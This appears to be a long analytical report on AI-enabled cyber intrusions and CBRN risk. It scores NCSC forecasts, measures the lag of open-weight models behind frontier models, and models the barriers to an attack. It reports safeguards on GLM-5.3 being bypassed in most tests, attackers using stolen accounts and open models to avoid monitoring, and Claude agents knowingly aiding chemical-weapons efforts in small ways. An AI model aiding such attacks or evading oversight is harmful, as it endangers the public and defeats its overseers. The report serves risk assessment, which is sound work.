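| AI will increase intrusions by improving existing techniques, rather than creating new ones | Highly likely | Borne out | The attacks of autumn 2026 exploited familiar weaknesses |
| More state and non-state attackers will gain AI-enabled hacking tools | Highly likely | Borne out | Criminals, a lone activist and state groups all used agents |
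| Attackers will exploit AI systems connected to company networks | Almost certain | Borne out | One criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days |
| AI will help skilled attackers find unknown flaws | Highly likely | Borne out | The Changsha group found several |
| Only highly capable states will be able to use AI's full potential in the near term | None given | Overtaken | Criminals and an activist used similar methods to a state group |
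| Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks will appear | Unlikely | Undecided | People still choose targets and supervise |
| Skilled people will need to stay in the loop | None given | Undecided | People have stayed, but how skilled they must be is unclear |
| AI-assisted attackers will be harder to detect and track | Highly likely | Undecided | Most current tools are easy to detect, but some attackers adapt quickly |
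| Critical systems will become more vulnerable, if defences do not improve | Realistic possibility | Undecided | Nobody has published a suitable measure |

The NCSC's best forecast was that access would widen. It gave this an 80–90% chance, including for non-state attackers, and it happened within about a year. The NCSC was less accurate about the details. It expected skilled criminals to get round the safeguards on commercial models and then sell AI hacking tools as a service. But many attackers used free software with open-weight models, so they had less need of a skilled supplier. The NCSC also expected novices to gain mainly in opportunistic information gathering and disruption, which seems too modest given that novices were stealing data from dozens of organisations.

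The hardest forecast to score is that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely. If "fully automated" strictly means that nobody chooses the target, approves a step or reviews the results, no public case qualified by early December 2026, so the forecast still held. People chose the targets even in the most autonomous operations that Anthropic found, where agents worked for hours or days with minimal human input.

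Under a looser reading, a person could name the target and collect the results, as long as agents did everything in between. Some of the criminal operations come close to this, including the one in which agents did nearly all the work of taking data from the software provider's customers. But Anthropic doesn't establish that agents also carried out the original break-in without help. The attack also might not count as "advanced", since it used no new technique.

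The forecast's wording is also ambiguous. The NCSC wrote that the "development" of such attacks was unlikely, which could mean only the ability to carry them out. Agents had already taken over AISI's simulated Zero Energy network unaided, which the NCSC called "a significant step up in cyber capability", as KBY Technologies reports. If simulations count, the forecast could fairly be considered overtaken by events, but as a forecast of what attackers would do to real organisations, it is still undecided.

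If the event does happen before the deadline, a forecast of "unlikely" would score between 0.42 and 0.56. That is clearly worse than a coin toss but far better than the 0.90 or more that "remote chance" would have scored. The NCSC allowed for a substantial chance that the event would happen, which was sensible given how quickly AI was improving.

But it stated flatly, with no probability attached, that "skilled cyber actors will need to remain in the loop". That statement may be becoming outdated. Anthropic says that operators very often gave their agents a general goal without fully understanding the systems they were attacking. However, in 2026 the NCSC's chief technology officer still described the people who use AI to find flaws faster as "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals", according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. The two observations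 may concern different work, since finding an unknown flaw in well-tested software probably still takes more expertise than sending an agent to look for exposed passwords.

Only the claim about highly capable states has clearly failed, and it too carried no probability. According to Anthropic, the spread of AI has given small criminal groups and state organisations access to the same advanced capabilities, and they now differ more in intent than in sophistication. This may go too far, because the Russian espionage group had agents that noticed when security products detected its malicious software and then rebuilt the software, and it sustained a campaign against diplomats and defence companies that few criminals could match. States may also use AI in ways that no company can see. But non-state attackers have done enough with ordinary commercial models to disprove the idea that only states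 could use them for advanced operations.

The evidence on detection is mixed. The NCSC expected AI to make attackers harder to identify and stop, and the Russian group's methods support that. But Martin reports that in November 2026 the NCSC said the tools behind the recent rise were noisy and easy to detect, though future ones might not be.

The NCSC was better at predicting how AI would help attackers than whom it would help. It correctly expected faster and more frequent versions of old attacks, but it overestimated how much expertise and money attackers would need. Its correct predictions were also safer, because almost any improvement in AI would have made some part of hacking more efficient. Its claims about training data and highly capable states were riskier, and they turned out to be wrong. The agency has since published a new assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*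 (2026), which extends its projections to 2028.

Officials also did well over shorter periods. The Five Eyes warning of June 2026 gave a timescale of months, and the rise began about three months later. Martin reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, wrote on 21 September that AI-enabled attacks would probably grow because automated defences could not yet keep up. The NCSC later said the growth had begun that same month. Like the AI companies' warnings about their own next models, these warnings were closer to early reports than to forecasts.

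### Weak attribution and late reports

All of these marks depend on investigators recognising that an attacker used AI, which they often have to infer. The FBI lists signs such as unusually fast decisions and quick corrections after a failed request. But ordinary automated software can also be fast, and an attacker who uses AI only to plan or write programs may leave no such signs on the victim's network.

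Investigators can also suddenly get better at recognising AI agents, which would look like a rise in attacks. Suppose attackers use AI agents in 1,000 incidents every month. If investigators recognise 5% of them in August and 20% in November, after official warnings have explained what to look for, the recorded number rises from 50 to 200 even though the number of attacks hasn't changed. Better recognition cannot explain Japan's October surge, because the country's regulator counts every reported breach whether or not anyone suspects AI. But it could explain part of the increase that the NCSC and the FBI describe, and neither has published the numbers that would show how much.

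AI companies have better evidence of what the AI did because they can read the attacker's requests. But Anthropic sees only the use of its own models, and Mishcon de Reya points out that sophisticated attackers may choose open-weight models or other companies' models to avoid being watched. The public record of what happens inside an AI-run attack therefore largely covers attackers who used one company's models, either as customers or with access stolen from customers.

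Such theft also makes it harder to tell who the attacker is. Several of the attackers Anthropic describes ran their agents through stolen customer accounts, so the activity at first appeared to come from the legitimate owner. Anthropic also no longer considers sophistication a reliable sign that a state was responsible. This matters for forecasts about non-state actors because states often carry out attacks on critical infrastructure. British officials traced three-quarters of such attacks over one year to hostile states, according to Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months*. The FBI's warning about critical infrastructure therefore doesn't show that criminals or lone attackers were behind most of the activity.

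Evidence also arrives late. Anthropic detected the Chinese campaign in September 2025 and disclosed it two months later, and some of the operations it described in September 2026 dated from December 2025. If someone carries out a fully automated attack in the last weeks of 2026, the public may not hear of it until late 2027. Any judgement on 1 January 2027 that the NCSC's forecast was correct would therefore be provisional.

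## How soon does a frontier capability become available without safeguards?

Most of the attackers that investigators identified in 2026 were not using the strongest AI. A government can train its own model or try to steal one, but a criminal gang or a lone attacker has to use what somebody else makes available. When a company first develops a capability therefore matters less to them than when they can use it without refusals or monitoring.

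The time between those two dates also gives defenders a head start. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic.

### Four routes to unsupervised access

A developer can release an open-weight model, and anyone can then remove its refusals. A closed model's parameters can be stolen. Resellers can offer access to a commercial model, which hides the real user from the company, although the requests usually still pass through the company's filters. Safeguards can also fail because users get around them or because the company leaves a gap, as Anthropic did with its contractors' chats.

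Nobody can recall a model's weights once others have copied them, whereas a company can still close a resold account or repair a filter. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, accepted before it published GLM-5.3 that it could not control how people would modify or use it, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Unsupervised access begins when the first of the four routes opens. Someone could steal a model before its release, in which case there would be no delay. Nobody can forecast a particular theft, but researchers can measure how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. That lag gives the latest date for unsupervised access, as long as developers keep publishing strong open-weight models.

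A published model can be too large to run on a laptop. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. At one byte per parameter, the model would take up 2.8 terabytes of memory, so a lone attacker would have to rent servers or pay a hosting company to run it. A host could turn away a suspicious customer, who could then try another.

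### How far behind the open models are

In July 2026 AISI published its first comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave open and closed models the same 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and matched each open model to the closed model with the closest results. The lag is the time between the two models' release dates. AISI then repeated the comparison on its cyber ranges, including The Last Ones, which has 32 steps.

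| Open-weight model | Closest closed model on short tasks | Lag on short tasks | Result on The Last Ones | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | 4 months | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older | $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older | $1.19 |

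AISI put the best open model 4 to 7 months behind closed models, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. On the long attack, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model released 7 months earlier, so it was more than 7 months behind.

AISI treats the longer lag on ranges as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. AISI also cannot tell whether open models stall partway through an attack because they lack the hacking skill for the next step or because they lose track of a long plan.

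A full run on the range cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, nearly twice as much as with GLM-5.2 and 71 times as much as with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The saving matters little if the cheaper model cannot finish the attack. But on short tasks that DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 both solved every time, the open model cost $0.28 per task and the closed model cost $12.50. AISI based these figures on advertised prices, so an attacker's real costs could differ.

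Later that month, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts. On a separate test with 41 flaws in browser software, it never gained full control, while the best closed models did so about 20 times. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either test.

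A 10% success rate could be enough for a criminal, even though it would be poor for a product. An attacker who made one attempt on each of ten targets as weak as the simulated network would have a 65% chance of at least one break-in, if the attempts were independent. Irregular also thinks reliability is now the main difference between open and closed models. Kimi K3 was the first open model to complete one of Irregular's long attack scenarios, a few months after closed models first did so, but the best closed models were more consistent at finishing an attack once they had made partial progress.

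Other groups' estimates of the lag in hacking are similar.

| Estimate | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, for January to September 2025 | Several | 6–10 months |
| Lyptus, 2026 | Not a single named model | 5.7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The Lyptus figure comes from The Decoder. The CAISI figure comes from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to Claude Opus 4.6's.

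Epoch AI's lag is longer partly because it is counted back from a later date. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They counted back from late October, whereas AISI counts back from the open model's release. GLM-5.3's parameters came out at about the end of August, so AISI's method would give roughly five months. The lag is shortest when a strong open model is released, then grows month by month until the next one.

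### Adding the lag to a date

The forecast itself is one addition:

date of unsupervised access = date of the frontier model + lag.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month. If open models lag by 4 to 7 months, equally capable ones would appear between August and November 2026. Lyptus' figure of 5.7 months would mean late September, and the older range of 6 to 10 months would mean October 2026 to February 2027.

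This was a real test of the method because the two April models had made an unusually large jump. AISI said in July that its measured lag did not predict whether open models would repeat that jump. Anthropic had warned in April that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", and AISI had warned that open models could "soon" have them, according to MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*. Neither warning named a month, so only the addition gives a checkable date.

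Kimi K3, due for open release by 27 July, did not meet the condition. It had finished The Last Ones once, but it did not gain full control in the browser test, so it fell well short of the April models.

Z.ai's open model GLM-5.3 came much closer to the frontier. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic wrote on 29 September that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived", and found that simple methods got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and gains if customers distrust unguarded rivals, but independent results mostly support its account of the model's ability. Epoch AI's index puts GLM-5.3 two points below GPT-5.5 and five below Mythos Preview. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes how Epoch AI's staff used GLM-5.3 to build a working attack on the Firefox browser. In October the model completed 3 of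 Irregular's 13 long cyberattack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

The remaining uncertainty about the delay is a few months at most. Moonshot published the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. On 8 December, AISI reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the model did about as well on three new cyber ranges as Mythos 5, which dates from June. On the first, it completed the attack in three of ten attempts, against two of ten for Mythos 5, and each success cost about $42, according to Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*. A difference of one run could easily be chance, so the two models may not be exactly level. The gap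 from June to November is five months, which is again within AISI's estimate of the delay.

The April abilities therefore became publicly available without effective safeguards between about the end of August and November 2026, as the addition predicted. Using the older lag would have given a date of October at the earliest. That is too late if GLM-5.3 counts as matching the April abilities, but about right if only Kimi K3.1 Pro does.

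Adding the same lag to GPT-6 Astra's release date of 3 September 2026 gives January to April 2027, which fits the NCSC's forecast of 2027. Open models are still some way behind Astra. Martin reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro failed on Zero Energy, which Astra had completed.

Unsupervised access did not immediately lead to disaster. In early October Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos had been open from April, because GLM-5.3 had been public for more than a month with little visible effect. By 30 October, after a wave of serious software flaws and reported break-ins, Lambert largely stood by this but was "nervous about it". The NCSC reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks that began in September, within weeks of GLM-5.3's release. It has not said publicly which open models the attackers used, so the timing alone does not establish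 a connection.

### What could change the lag

A lag in months can shrink without open models getting any closer in ability. If a closed model's time horizon doubles every *d* months and open models are *L* months behind, closed models can handle tasks

2^(L/d)

times as long. Lyptus' lag and its doubling time since 2024 are both 5.7 months, so on its figures closed models handle tasks twice as long. If open developers stayed exactly that far behind while the doubling time fell to four months, the lag would fall to four months too.

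This may explain some of the narrowing since 2025. AISI first estimated the doubling time at eight months and later at 4.7 months. If progress accelerated between the two periods, open models went from roughly 0.75–1.25 doublings behind to 0.85–1.5, so the gap did not shrink. If the doubling time was 4.7 months throughout, the gap did shrink, from 1.3–2.1 doublings to 0.85–1.5. AISI's later estimate covers the whole period since late 2024, which favours the second reading, but the ranges are wide.

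Chip export rules could lengthen the lag. Chinese companies made all the leading open models in these comparisons, and American rules restrict their access to the most advanced chips. Z.ai has at least partly managed without those chips. It trained GLM-5 entirely on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, according to TechBriefly's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.1 model surpassing competitors in benchmarks* (2026). The rules may still have slowed Z.ai down.

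Tighter rules would also take time to show an effect. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, released two months earlier, and that Z.ai attributes all the improvement to further training. A developer cut off from the computing power for a new base model could probably keep improving its old one for a while, although further training also needs chips.

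Copying from closed models can shorten the lag. In distillation, a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers, which is cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so weak at building attacks, possibly because closed models refuse much of this work and so provide fewer answers to copy. If so, keeping the strongest hacking models from the public would lengthen the lag as well as block direct misuse. In June the American government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Mythos, Martin writes, and an open model still matched Mythos 5 five months after its launch. Restricted access evidently did not hold open developers back for long, though they might have been faster without it.

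Developers could also remove dangerous material from the training data, so that a model never learns it and switching off refusals does not reveal it. This seems more promising for biology than for hacking, because the most dangerous biological knowledge is a fairly distinct body of writing, whereas a model that can write, test and repair ordinary software already has much of what an attacker needs. But an agent with a browser might look up some of the removed material, and someone who has the missing texts could train the model on them.

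The surest way to lengthen the lag would be for the leading open developers to wait longer before publishing their models, or to stop publishing them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's parameters for two weeks while selected security partners tested it. That gave defenders a little time, but two weeks is short compared with a lag of several months. Axios reported in August that the Trump administration appeared to be considering rules for open models, but American rules would not bind a Chinese company that publishes from Beijing.

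### Does the same lag apply to biology?

AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other fields, and the evidence on biology is thin. The safety nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both hacking and biology tasks, and GLM-5.2 refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. This suggests that the lag in biology is similar to the lag in hacking, but "a few months" on one set of tests is too vague to use in the addition with any confidence.

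CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models did, though it was more reluctant than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were right, so the test shows weak safeguards but does not measure the lag in ability.

CAISI's other results show how much the gap can vary by subject, even between the same two models.

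| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| Harder science problems | 74.5% | 83.0% |
| Rewriting programs in another computer language | 41.7% | 80.1% |
| Building attacks from known software flaws | 21.4% | 57.2% |

Both science tests include biology. The near-tie on the first may mean only that its questions are now too easy to separate strong models, but GLM-5.2 was also much closer on the harder science problems than on either kind of computer work. If that pattern holds for dangerous biology, open models could reach a given level sooner there than in hacking, at least on written questions.

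Evaluators also disagree about whether the lag is longer for hacking than for other abilities. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was four months behind the frontier in hacking and six months behind overall, where it matched GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Epoch AI found a longer lag for hacking, at six to seven months, than overall, where the lag has averaged four months since January 2026. The two used different tests and counted from different dates. A lag measured in one field is therefore only a rough guide to the lag in another, and could easily be wrong by a few months.

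Anthropic and OpenAI first added stronger biological safeguards between May and July 2025. Open models trailed closed ones by 6 to 10 months for most of that year, which suggests that comparable open models would appear roughly between November 2025 and May 2026. CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 matched a December 2025 model in overall ability fits this estimate, although overall ability may not include the relevant biology. The experts who thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk of an epidemic had assumed that frontier models would stay closed, but by mid-2026 an open model had probably passed the general level of ability at which companies first added these safeguards.

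The closed models of mid-2025 did not help Hong and colleagues' novice volunteers finish the core tasks, even with the safety classifiers off. An equally capable open model would probably have done no better.

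## What stands between a capable AI and an attack?

Capable models are now available without effective safeguards, but there is no public record up to December 2026 of an attacker using AI to help cause mass casualties with a CBRN weapon. This doesn't surprise sceptics, who think a lack of information was seldom the main obstacle for would-be attackers.

### The early evidence

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin and colleagues questioned whether anyone had a sound account of how AI would raise biological risk, and whether researchers had tested that account properly. In one account, chatbots give attackers information and help them plan. In another, specialised biological tools, such as programs that predict the shapes of proteins, help people design more dangerous organisms or toxins.

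Peppin and colleagues listed four studies of chatbots. The earliest gave chatbots to three small groups of students with no scientific training and reached an alarming conclusion, but it had no comparison group using only the internet. RAND, with 45 participants, and OpenAI, with 100, included such a group and found no statistically significant gain from using chatbots. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" without giving the number of participants or full statistical details. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific took part in three of the four studies.

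Their more basic objection was that information helps mainly with the early steps of a biological attack, which runs from an intention to an idea, then to genetic data, a living organism, tests and finally a release. Peppin and colleagues knew of no study that had measured how help with those early steps changes the chance of a release. They also expected the specialised tools to progress slowly and unevenly, because the data for training them is expensive and often private.

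Some of this criticism is now out of date. Zhang and colleagues have since found a large gain on computer tasks compared with using the internet alone, and Hong and colleagues have run a trial in a real laboratory. Peppin and colleagues also thought that language models without specialised biological data or abilities were unlikely to present a risk. Within months, o3, a general-purpose model, outscored most virologists on questions about their field.

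The objection about the chain has held up better. Even the laboratory trial gave people equipment and materials and did not require them to hide anything. No researcher could lawfully test the whole chain with a real weapon, so sceptics who wait for that evidence will not get it before an attack. Peppin and colleagues instead called for analysis of the whole chain and wrote that dismissing the possibility of AI-assisted attacks "would be irresponsible".

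Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments create a false sense of security by relying too much on the need for tacit knowledge as a barrier. They discuss a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. His case shows that a determined amateur can sometimes master difficult practical work. But making an explosive is quite different from making a virus, and one success is little evidence of how many others tried and failed.

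### Decades of failures and warnings

Sceptics can also point to history. Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists, and Righetti cites an estimate that it spent about $60 million, adjusted for inflation, on weapons of mass destruction. The cult failed several times to make biological weapons and turned to a nerve agent instead. Its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people. Al-Qaeda spent about $900,000 on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people without any such weapon.

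Smaller plots have done no better. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) cites an Indian research institute's count of more than 40 plots and incidents involving one plant toxin since the late 1970s. None caused mass casualties, because the perpetrators generally produced only crude, impure material. The letters that killed five Americans in 2001 contained an effective biological agent, but the FBI concluded that a government biodefence scientist had sent them.

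Officials and experts often expected worse. Fear that terrorists might obtain such weapons helped lead the United States to invade Iraq in 2003, but inspectors found no stockpiles there. In 2005, experts gave even odds of a CBRN attack within five years. Whether they were right depends on whether an attack has to cause mass poisoning to count. In 2006 and 2007, insurgents in Iraq set off bombs containing a toxic industrial chemical, but the explosions caused most of the deaths.

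This record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Suppose all 40 toxin plots were serious attempts at mass murder and each had the same chance *p* of succeeding. The chance that all 40 would fail is (1 − *p*)⁴⁰, which is above 5% if *p* is below about 7%, so 40 failures cannot rule out a success rate of that size. Some of the plotters probably meant to kill only one person, so the record includes even fewer attempts at mass murder.

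The past attackers also had no patient expert to consult. If they failed because their material was impure, better technical advice might have helped, although the case of Aum's scientists shows that expertise alone doesn't guarantee success.

One recent case did involve AI. In November 2025, police in the Indian state of Gujarat broke up a plot in which a doctor had allegedly turned an apartment into a makeshift laboratory under the direction of a handler from an Islamic State affiliate. According to Alexe, the doctor had used search engines and at least one chatbot to research chemicals and suppliers, but had not yet isolated the toxin. Nobody knows whether the doctor would have succeeded if police had not intervened, or whether the chatbot contributed anything that the search engines had not.

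Alexe worries more that AI will make plots harder to detect. Investigators have traditionally looked for unusual purchases, travelling specialists and suspicious laboratories. Someone who does the early research in private conversations with a chatbot gives them less to notice. If past plots failed partly because the police found them in time, AI could make attacks more likely even if it doesn't make anyone better at laboratory work.

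### Few people would try, and fewer would persist

Even an easy attack needs someone who wants to carry it out. *Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), a year-long study sponsored by a US defence agency, calls intent the "linchpin". Experts interviewed for the study complained that risk analysts expect too much originality from attackers, most of whom stick to methods they know. Attackers can also choose guns or explosives, which are easier to get, use and control.

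Righetti's figures suggest this argument is strong at present. About 30,000 people with PhDs could make a virus, and roughly 0.3 in a million of them would try in a given year. That implies one attempt by a capable PhD holder about every 110 years. Capable science graduates would make one attempt about every 170 years.

But even if intent is rare, the number of attempts grows with the number of people able to make one. By the same figures, AI coaching would make 2.2 million science graduates capable of an attack. Righetti also assumes that the share of them who would try each year doubles, from 0.03 to 0.06 in a million. They would then make an attempt about every eight years. Most of these attempts would still fail to cause an epidemic, because police might stop the attacker or the virus might not spread.

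Most people who did try would soon give up. Righetti estimates that, of would-be attackers who have put in a month of work, 32% would continue for three months, 16% for six and 8% for a year. In other words, roughly 1/*t* of them would last *t* months. The estimates draw on past terrorist plots and a survey of experts and superforecasters, who expected even less persistence. As a rough check, Righetti also looked at how long people keep up diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships.

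An AI that helped only people willing to spend a year on the work would therefore reach about 8% of those who had lasted a month. To raise the overall success rate much, it would have to help people who would otherwise stop after three to six months. It could do this by saving time as well as by teaching skills. If AI cut a year's work to six months, the share of people who lasted long enough would double to 16%, even if nobody became more skilled.

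### Three barriers and how to test them

Righetti models the chain as six numbers multiplied together: how many people have the education and money, what share could do the laboratory work, what share could overcome the practical obstacles outside it, what share would try, how likely a released virus is to start an epidemic, and how many people would die. AI could change several of these numbers by lowering three technical barriers, and Righetti proposes a test for each.

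| Barrier | Difficulty now | Result that would show AI had lowered it | Difficulty then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a virus that could cause an epidemic | Hard | Experts testing AI produce a design that most judges on a security panel think could rival COVID-19 | Medium |
| Getting materials and avoiding detection | Medium | In a randomised trial, science graduates with AI write attack plans that judges score at 7 out of 9 on average | Easy |
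| Making the virus in a laboratory | Hard | In a randomised trial, AI raises the share of science graduates who succeed by ten percentage points | Medium |

The judges in the first test would need some leeway, because nobody could safely check whether the design worked. Righetti's example of a worrying result is a greater than one-in-three chance that each infected person would infect more than one other. The second test gives graduates two weeks and measures only what they write, so it might miss the effects of an attacker's nerves, bad luck or careless purchases.

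Experts agreed that the middle barrier was the lowest. They agreed less about the other two, and Righetti calls the evidence on those limited. Many interviewees compared the defences to slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice has holes and an attacker gets through only where the holes line up. Losing one defence does less harm if the others are strong, but losing two can multiply the risk.

Righetti puts the average toll of lone-wolf epidemics at about 2,000 deaths a year at present and 14,000 if AI lowers the second and third barriers. If AI also helps find a suitable virus, the estimate rises to 50,000, with a range from 3,000 to nearly a million. These averages combine many years without an attack and a few disasters.

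Biology makes the first barrier higher. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina explains that viruses tend to be highly lethal or highly contagious, but rarely both. A virus that kills people quickly has less time to spread. Overcoming this trade-off is very hard but not impossible. Several of the five cases of biological misuse that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 involved attempts to do so, and one may have had links to a state or military research group.

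Company tests cover only parts of these barriers. In the planning trial before the release of Claude Opus 4, every plan people wrote with the model contained a critical failure, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic finds it hard to judge how much its models would help with a real project lasting months, because it does not know who the attackers would be or how skilled they would be, and because experts disagree about tacit knowledge.

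In February 2026 Anthropic called its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible". By August it was acting as though its models could significantly help people obtain such weapons, according to a news report on the investment site Webull. The overall risk can stay low even when a model is capable of giving dangerous help, because safeguards block most requests and few people want to carry out an attack.

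### What multiplying the steps can hide

An invented example shows how barriers combine. Suppose an attack has five independent steps and an attacker has a 30% chance of completing each. The chance of completing all five is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. If AI raises the chance to 80% for three of the steps, the overall chance rises to 0.8³ × 0.3², or 4.6%, about 19 times as high.

If AI cannot help with the other two steps, the overall chance cannot exceed 0.3², or 9%, even if AI makes the first three certain. That is still 37 times the starting figure, so the limit alone does not show that the added risk is small.

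The assumptions matter more. The steps are unlikely to be independent, because someone who is good at one is often good at the next. Suppose one attacker in ten is highly skilled and has an 84% chance of success at every step, while the rest have a 24% chance. The average at each step is still 30%, but the overall chance without AI is now 4.3%, almost all of it from the highly skilled attackers.

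Attackers can also retry a failed step. Three independent tries raise a 30% chance of success to 66% (1 − 0.7³). Some steps allow only one try, because an arrest usually ends the project. The last row of the table assumes one kind of attacker, who gets three tries at each step that AI helps with and one try at each of the other two.

| Assumption | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
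| Independent steps, one try each | 0.24% | 4.6% | 19 |
| One attacker in ten is highly skilled | 4.3% | 6.8% | 1.6 |
| Three tries at the steps AI helps with | 2.6% | 8.8% | 3.4 |

In both of the more realistic cases, an attack without AI is more likely to succeed than it would be if the steps were independent, and AI makes a smaller relative difference. A forecaster who multiplies independent steps may therefore underestimate the danger today and overestimate the factor by which AI would increase it. But the averages don't show the large change among less skilled actors, whose chance of success in the second row rises 37-fold, from 0.08% to 2.9%. That increase matters a great deal if there are far more of them than the example assumes.

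An attacker might also recruit people to help with the weak steps, as Aum did. That makes the technical work easier, but every recruit might make a mistake or tell the police. Lone attackers avoid this problem, which is one reason an AI assistant might be more valuable to them than to a group.

Righetti's model accounts for some of these complications by treating PhDs, science graduates and everyone else separately, and by factoring persistence into the laboratory success rate. It still relies on assumptions about how skill, motive and caution are correlated within each group, and there have been too few attacks to test them.

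### Chemical weapons

Terrorists have come closer to using chemical weapons on a large scale than any other CBRN weapon. Attackers do not have to keep an organism alive, but they need the right starting chemicals, many of which governments control, and must handle the product without poisoning themselves. A chemical does not spread from one victim to the next as an infection does, so harming more people takes more material.

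Bajema and Zarka asked specialists how AI might affect each stage of developing chemical weapons, with 17 to 34 people answering each question. Respondents agreed that AI could help predict which molecules are toxic and propose new ones, but thought that production required skilled people and suitable facilities. Bajema and Zarka conclude that people who already know some chemistry would gain the most. For many familiar chemical weapons, existing methods work well enough that an attacker has little reason to invent a new one.

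Anthropic covers chemical weapons in its risk report but prioritizes biological agents that could cause a pandemic. It thinks attackers would probably need many smaller chemical attacks to reach a catastrophic death toll, which would give the authorities chances to stop them. That reasoning depends on how many deaths count as a catastrophe.

The Amazon study, one of the few public trials of chemical uplift, found no material improvement in the plans people wrote. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) covers Anthropic's report that, in tests where Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 operated a computer for the user, the models in some cases knowingly supported efforts towards chemical weapons "in small ways". This shows that an agent may help when it should refuse, but not that its help would make an attack more likely to succeed.

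### Radiological and nuclear weapons

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic says it no longer concentrates on radiological and nuclear weapons because the main obstacle to developing them is access to materials, whereas knowledge can do much more to speed up the development of chemical and biological weapons. The company was still working with the US Department of Energy to understand the nuclear risk, but did not assess it in the report.

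This reasoning is strong for nuclear weapons. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes large facilities and a lot of money. Bajema and Zarka note that the open scientific literature already explains the basic physics, while the details of weapon designs remain classified. A chatbot therefore has little to add to what a terrorist group can read, and it cannot supply the material. The specialists in the survey expected AI to give more help to states starting a nuclear programme.

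A group might instead try to steal the material, and estimates of how likely that is to work differ enormously. Righetti points to two scholars, Bunn and Mueller, who used similar models of nuclear terrorism and reached vastly different conclusions. This can happen when a plot has many steps. With 20 independent steps and a 50% chance of success at each, a plot would succeed less than once in a million attempts. At 80% per step, it would succeed about once in 87. Two experts who disagree moderately about each step can therefore differ by a factor of about 12,000 on the whole plot.

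Radiological weapons are a harder case, and Bajema and Zarka do not treat them separately. Radioactive materials have many civilian uses, so an attacker has more places to look for them than for the material for a nuclear bomb. Owners generally need a licence and must keep the material secure.

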